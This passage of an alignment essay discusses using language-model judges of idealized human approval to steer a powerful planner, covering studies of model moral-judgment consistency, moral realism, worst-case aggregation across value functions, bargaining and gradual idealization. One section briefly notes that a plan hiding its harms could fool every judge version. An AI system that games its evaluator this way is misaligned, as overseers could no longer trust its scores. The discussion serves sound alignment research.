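A commenter on *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* raises a deeper difficulty, borrowed from an older discussion. A robot's goal is for there to be no blue cells, and it models the world as a grid of cells with intrinsic colours. The real world contains no such grid, so more information doesn't tell the robot what it wants. Some human concepts might turn out to be like this, in which case full information would show that questions framed in those terms don't apply to the real world.

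### What current judges agree on

Language-model judges can reach the same verdicts as people while giving different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared models with human annotators on ethical cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the human majority on 88.3 to 88.9 percent of verdicts, about the same as the 88.1 percent agreement among the humans. The leading models agreed with one another 91.2 percent of the time. But models and people gave different moral grounds for their verdicts. Alexander's account predicts this pattern for ordinary cases, though the stated grounds may not be what produces a verdict.

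*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with answers to two international surveys and found that the models' errors were consistently larger on some harsher topics, such as political violence, terrorism and wife-beating. The surveys record what people say now, which may differ from what they would say after reflection.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on 2,939 everyday dilemmas and nearly 30,000 altered versions of them. It first measured how much each model's verdicts varied when the model judged the same dilemma repeatedly, on a scale where 0 means identical verdicts. Altering the dilemma changed the verdict 15% to 25% of the time when this variation was about 0.05, and 35% to 55% of the time when it was 0.4.

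These results give only indirect evidence about agreement on the options a strong optimizer would find, because people have written at length about violent subjects and contested dilemmas. But if judges waver on everyday dilemmas that have more than one plausible answer, it would be surprising if they were steadier on plans that nobody has discussed.

### If there are moral facts

Alexander says the problem arises only for people who, like him, think that morality depends on our conception of it. Someone who believes in moral facts can try to do what is actually right.

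Carlsmith, replying to a comment, distinguishes two forms of this belief. In the first, value doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, but idealized attitudes always converge on it. In that case, V1 and V2 can't disagree if both result from proper reflection, and the city has a definite target. In the second, idealized people may fail to find the truth, so every version of V could agree and still be wrong.

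Moral facts would therefore give the city a definite target, which it could miss, but they wouldn't make the judge any more accurate. The judge would still be trained on verdicts about ordinary cases, and those verdicts fit several moral systems. The city would still need some way to tell which system was true.

If no moral facts settle ethical choices, there is little reason to expect different ways of reflecting to settle them identically. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* points out that ethics has many such choices, or "free parameters". For example, even people who agree that only pleasure matters must decide exactly which kind of experience is best.

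### What horror at both extremes reveals

One commenter on Alexander's essay asked why he finds both extremes repugnant if he has no real moral system. The commenter argued that someone with no settled view should be indifferent, and that whatever produces Alexander's disgust could be the system he is looking for.

The commenter gjm replied that immediate reactions aren't the same as considered judgments. People may feel worse about killing cute animals than ugly ones but decide on reflection to ignore the difference, so they can react strongly to an outcome without having a considered judgment about it. gjm would hesitate to say that a person had a real opinion if rerunning their deliberation many times gave conclusions that changed with their mood.

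The other side replied that if endless reflection never ranks two options, the person's actual judgment may be that they are incomparable. gjm noted that this differs from judging them equally good. Someone might be unable to rank an empty world against either of two worlds that mix happy and miserable people, yet still know which mixed world is better.

Strong disgust at both extremes seems to be evidence that both are worse than an ordinary good outcome. That would often be enough for the city, because a judge that gives both extremes a low score will keep the planner away from them. The disgust doesn't show which extreme is worse or what the best outcome is.

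People's horror at an outcome today is fallible evidence about idealized approval. Yudkowsky notes that most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and he expects that something about even a very good future would horrify people today. An informed and reflective person might accept some things that horrify people now and be horrified by others that people now accept.

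### Choosing by the worst case

Another commenter on *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* proposed a way for an agent to act without deciding which version is right. The agent collects a set of candidate value functions, scales them so that they roughly agree on ordinary cases, and chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest.

This works well in the two-version example. If the versions oppose each other beyond 3, the best of a million drafts by this rule scores about 3.2 on both, whereas maximizing V1 alone gives 4.9 on V1 and −0.9 on V2. If the versions are jointly normal, the rule sacrifices almost no approval, since the chosen draft averages about 4.8 on each.

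The commenter's guarantee that the result can't be worse than ordinary outcomes holds if an ordinary plan is always available, the right version is in the set, and the scores for every version are accurate. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose a city asked one language model to play several kinds of idealized resident and kept each plan's lowest score. All the scores would come from the same training, so a plan that hides its harms could score too high on every one.

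Under this rule, a low score on one version can also block a plan. If a plan scores +4 on nine versions and −0.1 on the tenth, while the present arrangement scores 0 on all ten, the rule keeps the present arrangement. Adding the exact opposite of V1 as a version is worse, because the lower of V1 and −V1 can never exceed 0. The planner can then do no better than an average draft, however many it writes. Somebody has to decide which versions are too perverse to include, and that decision again raises Carlsmith's difficulty about telling insight from brainwashing.

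Yudkowsky suggested a milder asymmetry, requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can follow. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the same essay, he demoted this rule from the core of his design, partly because it might make large improvements too hard to agree on.

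How much value we lose by choosing only plans that rate well on every version of idealized approval depends on what is at stake. For road safety, the loss is probably small. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) starts from the claim that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the value that people could achieve. If that is true on each version and the ranges don't overlap, choosing only such plans would exclude nearly all of the futures that are best on any one version.

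Bargaining between versions would avoid the veto, since a version that cares little about a question could concede it in return for influence on other questions. But bargaining has a weakness, which Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with pointing out. Suppose that if bargaining fails, one participant chosen at random decides everything, and that one percent of participants would create a hell for everyone else. The other participants value one another's preferred futures at 1 and this hell at −100. For them, failure is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would do slightly better by accepting a future worth nothing to them, so the one percent can demand almost everything.

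Another response is to stay close to familiar cases and move beyond them gradually. One of Alexander's commenters says that no morality works in every possible world, and would rather steer towards situations where moral choices are easy than answer questions about extreme ones. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests idealizing in small steps, with the judge at each stage approving the next, and Carlsmith agrees that this is a useful heuristic. Small steps keep the judge nearer to cases that people have thought about, but the result still depends on the order of the steps. Two cities with the same starting values could take different first steps, approve every step that followed and still end up with very different values.
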